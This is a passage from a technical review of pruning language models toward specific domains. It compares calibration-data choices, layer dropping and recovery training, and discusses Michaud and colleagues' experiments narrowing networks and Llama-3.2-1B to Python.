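They report no off-domain scores. By "generality" they mean the ability to do several kinds of task within the domain, and they never gave the medical model a legal test or the legal model a medical one. They did compare the masks (the patterns of kept and deleted weights) for different domains. At 50% sparsity, the weights kept for both of two domains made up as little as 35% of a matrix, which means that 70% of the weights kept for one domain were also kept for the other. Two random masks would share about 25% of a matrix, and two identical masks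 would share 50%. The authors nonetheless conclude that the masks are quite different. The overlap was lower in attention layers than in feed-forward layers.

### Sub-models for single programming languages

Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, pruned four models to 50% sparsity with plain Wanda. They changed only the calibration data, using 128 samples from code, mathematics, commonsense or translation datasets. The table gives each model's score before pruning and after pruning with the best calibration set for each task. The best set always came from the task's own domain, but picking the best of several slightly inflates the pruned scores.

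| Model | Code | Commonsense | Translation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 60.5 → 53.0 | 52.3 → 49.3 | 47.5 → 44.4 | 17.8 → 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5 → 47.3 | 61.4 → 58.2 | 53.0 → 51.3 | 32.9 → 27.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 52.9 → 47.1 | 40.6 → 38.9 | 50.4 → 48.6 | 46.4 → 36.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 71.0 → 61.0 | 54.7 → 52.5 | 51.5 → 49.5 | 26.8 → 21.7 |

Gemma lost less coding ability than CodeLlama-7B, a model trained specifically for code. Puccioni and colleagues suggest that Gemma's broader training made it more robust. But Mistral, which is also a general model, lost the most.

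All their numerical off-domain results come from CodeLlama-13B, which they pruned separately for four programming languages. They tested each pruned model on versions of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, in all four languages. A problem counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts passes its tests.

| Calibration language | Python test | Java test | C++ test | JavaScript test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
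| None (unpruned) | 71.0% | 68.3% | 64.1% | 67.7% |
| Python | 61.0% | 55.2% | 54.2% | 59.3% |
| Java | 56.1% | 60.1% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| C++ | 56.0% | 54.2% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| JavaScript | 56.7% | 55.7% | 50.9% | 60.2% |

The sub-models lost 8.2 points on average when the calibration data was in the language of the test, which is roughly the loss from pruning itself. They lost 12.4 points when the data was in another language. The wrong choice of domain therefore accounts for the extra 4.2 points, about a third of the 12.4-point loss, and pruning accounts for the rest.

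The split is approximate because each test has only about 160 problems, so 4.2 points is around seven problems, and Puccioni and colleagues drew each calibration sample only once. The matching sub-model scored highest on all four tests, but on JavaScript it beat the Python one by less than a point. Programming languages are also similar to one another, so pruning might remove more ability in a less similar subject.

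The evidence is thinner for more distant subjects. Puccioni and colleagues tested code sub-models on mathematics and mathematics sub-models on code. They describe the drop as slight, but show it only in a graph without printed values. Commonsense scores stayed fairly level whatever the calibration data, which they attribute to every sub-model keeping the weights for everyday knowledge. These tests are multiple-choice, so guessing also limits how far scores can fall. They also pruned with general web text and report that it was never the best choice for any task, but they don't print its scores, so readers can't tell how far behind it was.

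Puccioni and colleagues also compared the surviving weights in Gemma-7B using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of the weights kept by at least one sub-model that are not kept by both. In the four-weight example, the medical and code versions keep A, C and D between them but share only A, so their distance is 0.67. Two sub-models calibrated on different mathematics datasets were clearly closer to each other than a mathematics sub-model was to a translation one. They conclude that domains activate distinct regions of the model. The masks support a weaker claim, that calibration data changes the ranking of weights, because a weight near the cut-off can be kept for one domain and removed for another without mattering much to either.

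### Mixing domain text with general text

In *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025), Williams and colleagues measured general ability directly. Their method, MixCal, changes how SparseGPT computes H. It adds the activations from a domain passage and a general passage, weighted by √α and √(1 − α), and computes H from the sum. This captures how far the two kinds of text activate the same inputs, which the simpler approach of averaging two separate matrices would miss. They used equal weights (α = 0.5) and pruned five models to 50% sparsity, with 512 domain passages and 512 general ones.

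The legal tests covered court rulings, human-rights cases and law exam questions, and the biomedical tests used medical exams and research abstracts. The table gives average accuracy. SparseGPT was calibrated only on general text.

| Model | Legal: unpruned | Legal: SparseGPT | Legal: MixCal | Biomedical: unpruned | Biomedical: SparseGPT | Biomedical: MixCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.5 | 28.6 | 36.5 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 44.7 |
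| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 40.1 | 48.8 | 60.8 | 45.8 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.1 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 44.2 | 30.4 | 39.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 43.7 | 52.8 | 62.8 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 57.5 | 44.5 | 51.1 | 58.4 | 46.4 | 53.7 |

Across the five models, scores on the legal tests fell 12.7 points with SparseGPT and 5.4 with MixCal. On the biomedical tests they fell 13.2 and 6.3. By this measure, the calibration caused over half of the loss from general-text pruning in each domain, and pruning itself caused the rest.

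Some of the legal gain may come from familiarity with the tests, because Williams and colleagues took domain passages from the training portions of the same benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 2.7 points on the law exam questions, which had no training portion, against 8.7 on the legal tests as a whole. The biomedical gain looks more reliable, since scores on the biomedical exam questions without training data rose by 7.7 points.

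The table's off-domain results are average accuracy on ten general reasoning and language tests, such as everyday physics and story endings, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. Williams and colleagues also reran D-Pruner on the two Llama models, the only ones of the five that its code supports. Their rerun provides the off-domain scores missing from the 2024 work.

| Model | Unpruned | SparseGPT, general text | MixCal, legal | MixCal, biomedical | D-Pruner, legal | D-Pruner, biomedical |
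|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6 (9.3) | 57.5 (13.8) | 56.8 (13.6) | 56.8 (13.3) | 52.2 (16.0) | 52.1 (19.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 (7.3) | 62.6 (10.7) | 62.2 (10.7) | 63.4 (10.5) | 57.2 (12.6) | 59.1 (13.5) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.3 (13.1) | 56.6 (20.9) | 57.7 (18.9) | 58.1 (19.1) | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.2 (10.6) | 65.8 (15.2) | 66.1 (14.6) | 66.5 (14.5) | – | – |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 69.4 (7.1) | 65.4 (9.4) | 65.3 (9.5) | 66.2 (9.4) | – | – |

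MixCal lost four to five points of general accuracy on average, no more than SparseGPT did with general text alone. D-Pruner lost 8.7 to 10.6 points, only partly because of its focus on a domain. It also doesn't adjust the remaining weights after pruning. Wanda doesn't either, and it lost 7.2 points on each Llama model with general text. By that comparison, D-Pruner's domain scoring accounts for the other 1.5 to 3.4 points, between a sixth and a third of its total loss.

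The penalty meant to protect general ability seems to have done little. When Williams and colleagues varied its strength, λ, a hundredfold, the general accuracy of the legal version of Llama 3.2 3B changed by only about 0.2 points.

When Llama 3.2 3B was pruned for law using only legal text for calibration, it kept 89.3% of its original general accuracy. Giving general text a tenth of the calibration weight raised this to 91.5%, and SparseGPT calibrated on general text kept 93.3%. Using only legal text therefore accounts for about 4 of the 10.7 points lost, again a little over a third. The small share of general text recovered about half of those 4 points, which makes MixCal's result less surprising.

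All these off-domain tests measure everyday reasoning and ordinary prose, which a legal or medical model needs anyway. Williams and colleagues did not test the legal models on medicine or the medical models on law, where a narrow model would be more likely to show a gap. Neither they nor Puccioni and colleagues trained the pruned models further to see whether lost abilities came back.

### Calibrating on several domains at once

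Wu and colleagues have no target domain and want the pruned model to stay general. They mix Wikipedia, web text, code and mathematics in the calibration set, and they delete whole channels (rows or columns of the weight matrices) rather than single weights. Their comparison with single-domain calibration, which averages six commonsense tests, shows how much the mixture protects:

| Model | Sparsity | Unpruned | Single-domain calibration | Mixed calibration |
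|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25% | 65.4 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 65.4 | 35.9 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 65.0 | 58.9 | 60.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% | 65.0 | 45.1 | 46.7 |

The mixture prevented at most 1.5 points of loss. At 50% sparsity that was 5% of the loss on the smaller model and 8% on the larger, so nearly all the damage came from removing so many channels. Calibration data has less room to help here than with single weights, though it matters again in choosing which experts to keep in MoE models such as Qwen3-Coder. Individual test scores moved in both directions. In the 32B model at 50% sparsity, mixing raised the everyday physics score from 65.2% to 70.8% and lowered the elementary science score from 23.6% to 20.2%. Wu and colleagues ran no code or mathematics tests, so we don't know whether including code and mathematics texts preserved any ability in either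 subject.

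## Dropping whole layers

Wu and colleagues cut channels out of every layer and found that the choice of calibration text made little difference. Dropping a whole layer is coarser because it removes all of that layer's neurons and attention heads at once. Developers like the method because it is simple. Nearly everyone who has studied it wanted a smaller general model, so the evidence mostly covers kinds of task, such as recall, arithmetic and summarising, rather than subjects such as law.

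### Why a model can lose a layer

If x_ℓ is a token's list of numbers as it enters layer ℓ, and f_ℓ(x_ℓ) is the correction that the layer adds to it, the next layer receives

x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ).

Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers and adds a correction to it, so the final list is the starting list plus all the corrections. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reason in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that if the corrections were numerous and independent, a model could lose a few without much harm. They are not independent, because each correction depends on the earlier ones. Deleting a layer should still do little damage if its output closely resembles its input, and less damage late in the network, where fewer layers receive the altered list.

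The usual measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, define a layer's Block Influence as

BI = 1 − average of (x_ℓ · x_(ℓ+1)) / (‖x_ℓ‖ ‖x_(ℓ+1)‖),

where the average runs over all the calibration tokens. They delete the layers with the lowest BI. Gromov and colleagues use the angle itself, divided by π, and measure it only on the last token of each text. They compare the list before and after a block of n consecutive layers, and delete the block with the smallest angle. (Dong and colleagues use a similar comparison, before and after an expert layer, to weight tokens when they rank DeepSeek-R1's experts.)

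Take three invented layers that all receive the list (4, 3):

| Layer | Adds | Output | Cosine | Block Influence | Angle / π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.3) | (4.4, 3.3) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| C | (−4, 0) | (0, 3) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Both scores rank A first for deletion and B second. But suppose a later layer does not use the first number and is active only when the second exceeds 3.5. Deleting B would then change the model's answer, while deleting C would not.

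Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer with an arbitrarily low cosine-based score can still be essential. They construct a transformer in which removing the lowest-scoring layer takes accuracy from perfect to zero. The effect is milder in real models. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo looks unimportant by cosine similarity, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. The correlation between the score and the damage from removing a layer was moderate in one of the three models they examined (−0.46) and weak in the other two (−0.23 and −0.15).

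Deep layers tend to get low scores because their corrections are small relative to the list of numbers they change, which has little to do with what the layers compute. Men and colleagues show that, in a freshly initialised model of the common design, the list's norm grows with the square root of the number of layers it has passed through, while each correction stays about the same size. A correction at layer 36 therefore turns the list only about half as far as one at layer 9.

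### Two studies from 2024

Gromov et al. and Men et al. both published in March 2024. Gromov et al. pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers, then repaired them with QLoRA, a version of LoRA fine-tuning that also compresses the weights to 4 bits. The repair used 164 or 328 million tokens of general web text.

MMLU scores stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about 45–55% of layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Repair improved MMLU scores only modestly but helped next-token prediction far more, and the repaired models' prediction error rose slowly and steadily as layers were removed.

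The similarity score mattered less than the repair. Gromov and colleagues also tried dropping the deepest layers, except for the last one. Without repair, this was much worse than choosing layers by similarity, but after repair the two methods performed almost equally well. If the choice of layers matters this little, using domain text to choose them can't help much, at least for a model that will be retrained and then tested on general knowledge.

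Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of the weights from each of four models without retraining, choosing which layers to delete by scoring them on text from books. Although they ranked each layer separately, the ones they deleted always formed a single run near the end of the model. In Llama-2-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, they deleted layers 21 to 29. They kept the final layer because deleting it alone raised perplexity on books from 7.60 to 13.37, perhaps because its feed-forward block acts as part of the step that converts the hidden state into a prediction.

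The table gives some of the 13 tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, and in XSum, it writes a one-sentence summary of an article.

| Test | Llama-2-7B | 9 of 32 layers dropped | Llama-2-13B | 10 of 40 layers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 35.7 | 32.3 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
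| XSum (summarising) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Average of all 13 tests | 47.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 |

The introduction to *ShortGPT* gives the 13B model's MMLU score after pruning as 52.2 rather than 54.7. Corrected for guessing, the 7B model lost about 7% of its MMLU score and 39% of its HellaSwag score. Both tests offer four options per question, so the format can't explain the difference between these losses. The 7B model could barely summarise after pruning, while the 13B model kept most of its ability.

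The same cut to a version of the 7B model compressed to save memory raised its perplexity from 8.03 to 40.78, yet its MMLU score rose slightly, to 43.35. MMLU is therefore a poor measure of the damage. The cut made the model 19% faster.

### What the multiple-choice scores miss

Gromov and colleagues also tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K and HellaSwag, and both scores began to fall as soon as layers were removed. They proposed two explanations. Deeper layers might do the more complicated computation that reasoning needs, or a pruned model might go wrong whenever it has to write many tokens before answering. To tell which was right, they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU questions. Those scores withstood pruning about as well as when the model answered directly, so they favoured the first explanation. The test was weak, though, because writing out its reasoning lowered the unpruned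 model's score from about 69% to 43%.

Later work supports both explanations. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) isolated arithmetic by asking for sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checking only the first token. Accuracy dropped substantially when they removed single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, even though the model did not have to write out a solution. In a longer solution, one pruned model set up a word problem correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192. Pruned models also made more bracket errors in code, such as closing a square bracket with a round one.

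Errors can also build up as the model writes. *ShortGPT* suggests this may explain the poor summaries it reports, and *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) traces how it happens. A multiple-choice answer usually depends on one prediction, but in generation each token becomes input for the next, so an early deviation persists and can ruin the text within a few steps. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows the effect on individual questions that a model had answered correctly both in its own words and from a list of options. After pruning, the model could often only pick the answer from the list.

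A model pruned for safety may still recognise a dangerous fact that it no longer writes out, so a test of free-form answers can make knowledge look deleted when it is only harder to reach. For ordinary use, the risk is overestimating the model, which can score well on multiple-choice questions and still be useless at writing.

Removing layers damages long reasoning before it damages other abilities. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B thinking budgets of 512 to 8,192 tokens. The unpruned model did better with a larger budget. This was still largely true with one layer removed, but with two or three removed, extra thinking brought no significant improvement. Their introduction, however, reports that performance on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, collapses after the removal of a single layer. MMLU scores declined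 only gradually over the same cuts. A smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, did worse after losing one layer. On one AIME problem it found the right prime, 17, and then repeated a single statement about divisibility by 17 until its output ended.

At higher sparsity, pruned models may stop finishing their answers. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) collected 61,440 attempts at 30 AIME problems from each pruned version of a newer MoE model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With 30% of layers removed, about 93% of the attempts did not end normally, and 226 were correct. With 50% removed, 45% ended normally, but only two of those were correct. Counting only finished answers would therefore make the more heavily pruned model look better.

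### How much retraining restores

Men and colleagues replaced the deleted layers of Llama-2-7B with small feed-forward networks and trained the resulting model on 50 billion tokens. Its average score rose from 41.2 to 43.2, less than a third of the way back to the original 47.8, and its summarising score rose only from 0.7 to 4.9.

Shrestha and colleagues worked with a single graphics card and a better source of training data, the unpruned model's own answers. With 25% of its layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B returned to nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tests that require writing. They then gave the models every advantage on GSM8K, retraining all the weights on the original models' solutions to GSM8K's own training problems:

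| Model | Unpruned | After dropping 25% of layers | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% |

Retraining therefore restored much of the lost math ability in two models and little in the third. Wang and colleagues found a similar result for long reasoning. Training on 10,000 worked solutions clearly helped versions of Qwen3-8B with two or three layers removed, but they fell further behind the unpruned model as the thinking budget grew.

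More training might close these gaps. The best evidence comes from Minitron, a public model made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, but it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, about half its baseline, and did not recover simple arithmetic. Minitron's developers, however, report stronger results after additional training on mathematics, code and instructions. Neither group tested whether recovered skills had survived in the remaining layers or had been learned anew.

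### Whether a layer belongs to a subject

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, came closest to finding a layer specific to one subject. They disabled one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling layer 23 in Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama, cut accuracy on mathematics by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10–30% and no single layer was critical. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23. The same layers were critical in four versions of each model, including one trained further by reinforcement learning, so Nepal and colleagues conclude that these layers become critical during the original training.

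Layer 23 also matters for coding, however. When Shrestha and colleagues removed it from Qwen-2.5-7B, unbalanced brackets in the model's code increased sharply. Removing most single layers harmed summarising far less than mathematics or coding. Layer 23 seems to matter for the exact, step-by-step symbol work that mathematics and programming share.

The format of the test may matter too. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on MathQA, scored as multiple choice. Removing early layers lowered the score by up to six points, and smaller losses continued into the middle of the network. The losses varied much less from layer to layer than those Nepal and colleagues found in the same model. Some of the layers that look critical for mathematics may instead be critical for writing out a calculation.

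Hinostroza and colleagues found sharper differences between tasks by scoring layers directly. They remove a layer, measure accuracy again, and compute

1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy with it − chance),

which has the correction for guessing built in. Removing block 14 of OLMo cut accuracy on MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, by about 41% and on CodeAlpaca, a coding dataset, by about 1%. Removing block 23 of Mistral raised MathInstruct accuracy by about 25% and lowered CodeAlpaca by about 6%. By cosine, the same layers looked much alike on every dataset. Ranking layers on a task's own training data also let Llama-3-8B keep over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers gone, which weakens the earlier conclusion that reasoning needs every layer. The comparison changed the scoring method as well, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the task's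 data.

The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of calibration text matters. Hinostroza and colleagues report that it affects their accuracy-based method when the aim is a general model. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) ranks layers by how much they increase the entropy of the list, and reports much the same order for general, medical and legal text. Removing 12 attention layers from Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B gave almost the same scores whichever text was used to choose them. That experiment left the feed-forward blocks in place, and its benchmarks may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference.

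Domains may differ more in which weights they use within a layer than in which layers they use. *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* (2024) compares how strongly each weight in Llama-2-7B responds to text from different domains. Responses were fairly similar across domains in shallow layers and diverged in deep ones, which suggests that each deep layer holds different weights for different domains. If so, dropping a deep layer removes a little of every domain, and a developer who wants to separate domains has to prune weights within the layer.

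None of these studies dropped layers to remove one subject, or to keep only one, and then tested the others. Gromov and colleagues reported MMLU only as an average over its subjects, so a subject whose score collapsed early could have gone unnoticed. They suggested choosing layers with data from different tests, and asked whether different kinds of question would fail at different depths. Running their method once with medical text and once with general text, then scoring each MMLU subject separately, would begin to answer that. On present evidence, dropping layers can damage mathematics and code much more than recall, but nobody has shown that it can remove medicine while preserving law.

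## Narrowing a toy network and Llama-3.2-1B by pruning and retraining

Researchers can more easily tell whether a neuron belongs to one skill when they know exactly which skills a network has. Michaud and colleagues therefore first trained tiny networks on two unrelated puzzles, then tried to remove the ability to solve one while keeping the other. They next worked with a network that recognises handwritten digits and with Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about 1.2 billion weights, which they narrowed to Python.

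### Scoring a neuron by deleting it

Michaud and colleagues delete a neuron, measure the damage, and call the result its ablation score:

s = | average loss with the neuron − average loss without it |

The loss is the model's prediction error, and both averages are over examples from the target domain. The researchers delete the lowest-scoring neurons until they reach the sparsity they want. They score the neurons only once, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots rescored after every cut.

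Unlike the scores of Pochinkov and Schoots and of Siam and colleagues, the ablation score uses only text from the target domain, so a neuron used for both Python and poetry can score as high as one used only for Python. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron whose deletion would lower the loss by 0.1 also scores as high as one whose deletion would raise it by 0.1, and the method keeps both.

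For Llama, where deleting every neuron in turn would take too long, the team estimated the damage from gradients. The attribution score is

ŝ = | Σ g_i w_i |,

where the sum covers every weight w_i that feeds the neuron or carries its output, and g_i is that weight's gradient. One set of gradients is enough to score all the neurons.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its initial rate as the neuron's weights shrink to zero. Suppose that shrinking a hypothetical neuron's weights by a fraction u raises the loss from 1.30 to 1.30 + 0.2u + 0.5u². Deleting the neuron (u = 1) raises the loss by 0.70, but its attribution score is only 0.20 because the squared term does not affect the initial rate.

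How well this works depends on the kind of part. On one batch of Python documents, the logarithms of the two scores correlated at 0.80 for feed-forward neurons but at 0.05 for residual dimensions, which are the individual positions in each token's list of numbers. Every layer reads from and writes to those positions, so deleting one changes the whole model, and the initial rate is probably a poor guide to the effect of so large a change.

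### A penalty that empties whole neurons

Michaud and colleagues also tried to make a network easier to prune by training it further on the target domain with a penalty on its weights. They minimised

L + λ Σ_g √(Σ w_i²),

where L is the loss, the outer sum runs over the neurons g, the inner sum runs over the weights of one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Statisticians call this penalty the group lasso.

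The group lasso penalizes each neuron by the length of its weight vector. Two neurons with lengths 3 and 4 add 7 to the total penalty, while a single neuron with length 5 adds only 5, so training tends to concentrate the computation in fewer neurons. Ordinary weight decay, which sums the squared weights, gives 25 in both cases and so has no such effect. Shrinking a neuron's length from 0.2 to 0.1 also reduces the group lasso penalty as much as shrinking it from 5.1 to 5.0. Neurons that do little for the target domain therefore shrink to almost nothing, and deleting them has very little effect.

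### Two puzzles in one network

The puzzles test parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. Each input is a 24-bit string, with six control bits followed by 18 task bits. Each control bit points to three task bits, with no overlap. The correct label is 1 if the task bits selected by the active control bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that control bit 1 points to task bits 1 to 3, control bit 2 to task bits 4 to 6, and so on. One input might be

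111000 101 100 110 010 010 000

The first three control bits are on, so the label depends on 101, 100 and 110. These contain five ones, so the label is 1. If the string began with 000111, the same task bits would give the label 0, because 010, 010 and 000 contain two ones.

The training data contained two "skill trees". The first had inputs with only control bit 1, 2 or 3 on, and inputs with all three on. The second had the same kinds of inputs for control bits 4 to 6. The composite skill, with all three bits on, is called A in the first tree and B in the second.

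Ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep A and B in separate neurons. After training, the connections were dense and had no obvious structure. Some neurons had high ablation scores on most subtasks, including some from both trees.

Michaud and colleagues then pruned to keep A, using 2,000 inputs to estimate the scores. Accuracy on A fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of recovery training on A restored it even at fairly high sparsity. The machinery for A must have survived the pruning, because composite skills are very hard to learn without their simple subtasks. On a similar task, none of 40 networks learned a composite skill from composite inputs only, but 27 of 40 did when the training data also included the simple subtasks.

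When the researchers pruned as far as they could while still getting A back to 98% accuracy, they could often recover some performance on B too. The result depended on the network's width and on the random numbers that set its starting weights, and they tried five of each. In some networks this short retraining did not bring B back, while in others it restored much of it. A developer who tested only one network, and happened to pick one where B did not return, would have concluded that pruning removes skills reliably.

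The team trained the network on A alone for 10,000 steps with the penalty at λ = 0.001, then recomputed the ablation scores and pruned. They could now delete more neurons without losing A, and they could not recover B at any sparsity. Since they could not recover B even after light pruning, the penalised training had probably removed most of it before they deleted any neurons.

The penalty also shrinks weights within shared neurons. Suppose a neuron has one weight of 3 that serves A and another of 4 that serves B, so its length is 5. Training on A doesn't require the second weight, and shrinking it to zero cuts the penalty from 5 to 3. But the network also trained for 10,000 steps without examples of B, and it might have forgotten some of B even without a penalty. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

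### Even digits

The second test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the target domain. Michaud and colleagues started from a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons that classified 98.7% of all test digits correctly. They compared four ways of making a small network for even digits:

- training a small network from scratch;
- distillation, which trains a small "student" network to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to each answer;
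- training the large network with the group-lasso penalty and deleting each neuron once its length fell below 0.05;
- deleting the neurons with the lowest attribution scores at once, then giving the rest recovery training.

Each method had to reach 97% accuracy on the even digits. For the same final network size, the two pruning methods needed fewer training examples to do this, particularly when that network was fairly large. They also worked at smaller sizes, since the other two methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. The group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. It often worked best to prune quickly, let accuracy drop, and then train without the penalty.

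### Narrowing Llama to Python

For the language model, the target task was predicting the next token in Python files from GitHub. Deleting feed-forward neurons by attribution score raised the loss quickly, even at low sparsity. First training the model on Python with the penalty for 70,000 steps made it easier to prune but slightly raised its loss. The team pruned three versions, trained with different penalty strengths, to 30%, 63% and 80% neuron sparsity. Recovery training on Python restored the lost performance in each.

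It also did so in a model that had never had the penalty. Pruning immediately and then retraining seemed more efficient overall, so Michaud and colleagues dropped the group lasso penalty for the rest of the language-model work. That suits a developer who only wants a small Python model. In the parity experiment, however, the penalty made the unwanted skill impossible to recover, while pruning followed by retraining often left it recoverable. The team chose the method that best preserved Python, and nobody knows which method would have removed more of the model's other abilities.

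The comparison with distillation and training from scratch used deeper cuts, which also removed residual dimensions. A feed-forward weight survives only if both its neuron and its residual dimension do, so the two cuts multiply. The last two columns work this out:

| Neurons removed | Residual dimensions removed | Feed-forward weights left | Attention weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
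| 80% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

Pruned models needed much less Python data to reach a given loss than models of the same final size trained from scratch or by distillation from Llama-3.1-8B. The group's *Narrow AI* data page on Hugging Face lists 20,000 steps of recovery training for the pruned models and 100,000 steps for those trained from scratch.

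The comparison favours pruning because a pruned model keeps what Llama learned in its original training, which the data count leaves out, while the distilled students started from random weights. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that distillation improves substantially if the student first has some general training, and using such students would have made the comparison closer. They also did not tune the training settings for each model size, some of the distillation runs failed, and they call the result tentative. It still supports their advice that a developer who already has a general model should prune it rather than distil it into a new one.

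### Random pruning catches up

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama at random and retrained it the same way. In the comparison they report, which removed 50% of neurons and 20% of residual dimensions, the model pruned by score did better at first, but the gap closed. At step 5,365 it had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3 (a perplexity of 3.67), and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

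(Matching the original is a low bar here. The original had no extra training on Python, and it would probably have improved if it had.)

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Llama has a set of "Python neurons". If 5% of the neurons held everything the model knew about Python, scored pruning would have kept nearly all of them, while random pruning would have removed about half. The randomly pruned model would then have had to relearn half of its Python, and it should have stayed behind for much longer than it did. The researchers conclude that Python ability does not sit in a separate group of neurons, or at least not in one that attribution scores can find.

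The qualification matters because weak scores could produce the same result. The attribution score for residual dimensions had almost no relation to the actual damage, so this part of the "scored" cut may have been close to random. The neuron scores were better, but they came from a single pass and included no comparison with other text.

Recovery training could also hide a real difference if the remaining half of the network has enough room to relearn Python from any starting point. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed connections at random before training, and the trained networks could match dense ones. These networks had no learned features to preserve, so their performance must have come from the training. But Llama recovered quickly and far outpaced models trained from scratch, so both versions must have kept a good deal of useful structure.

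In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found random pruning to be a strong baseline for structured pruning of language models, particularly at low sparsity. A method that beats random pruning only before retraining may save some retraining time, but it doesn't show where an ability is located.

### How features spread over many neurons would explain it

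In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network tracks, such as whether a line of code is inside a loop. A network can represent a feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons instead of with a single neuron, and each neuron can take part in many patterns. Michaud and colleagues cite work that found most features in language models are spread widely in this way.

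According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network needs more features than it has neurons. Each feature cannot have its own neuron, so the patterns have to overlap. Alternatively, the architecture may not favor aligning features with single neurons, or neurons may end up with mixed roles by accident during training.

Random pruning would work as well as scored pruning if features were spread evenly across neurons. Suppose that later layers receive a Python signal of strength 1 from a layer of 1,000 neurons, and a developer deletes 500 of them at random. If one neuron carries the whole signal, there is a 50% chance of losing it, and adjusting the other neurons won't bring it back. If each neuron carries 0.001, any 500 of them carry 0.5. Doubling the later layers' weights on the signal would then restore it to full strength, which takes little training. Scored pruning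 would do no better, because every neuron has the same score.

If the model spread its features for French or cookery as evenly, half of each of those signals would also survive a cut meant to keep only Python. Recovery training on Python would not restore them, so the model might do badly on French straight after the narrowing but need only a little French text to recover, much like the parity networks in which B came back. The narrowed model would then have lost less ability than its scores on other subjects would indicate.

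Real features are not this even, since scored pruning had an early lead in Llama. Michaud and colleagues also ask whether a general model's intelligence comes from many separate circuits for separate tasks or from one unified algorithm. If the circuits are separate, developers should in principle be able to move the relevant ones into a small model. If there is one unified algorithm, it may be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one, even in its own field.

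### Evidence for specialised neurons

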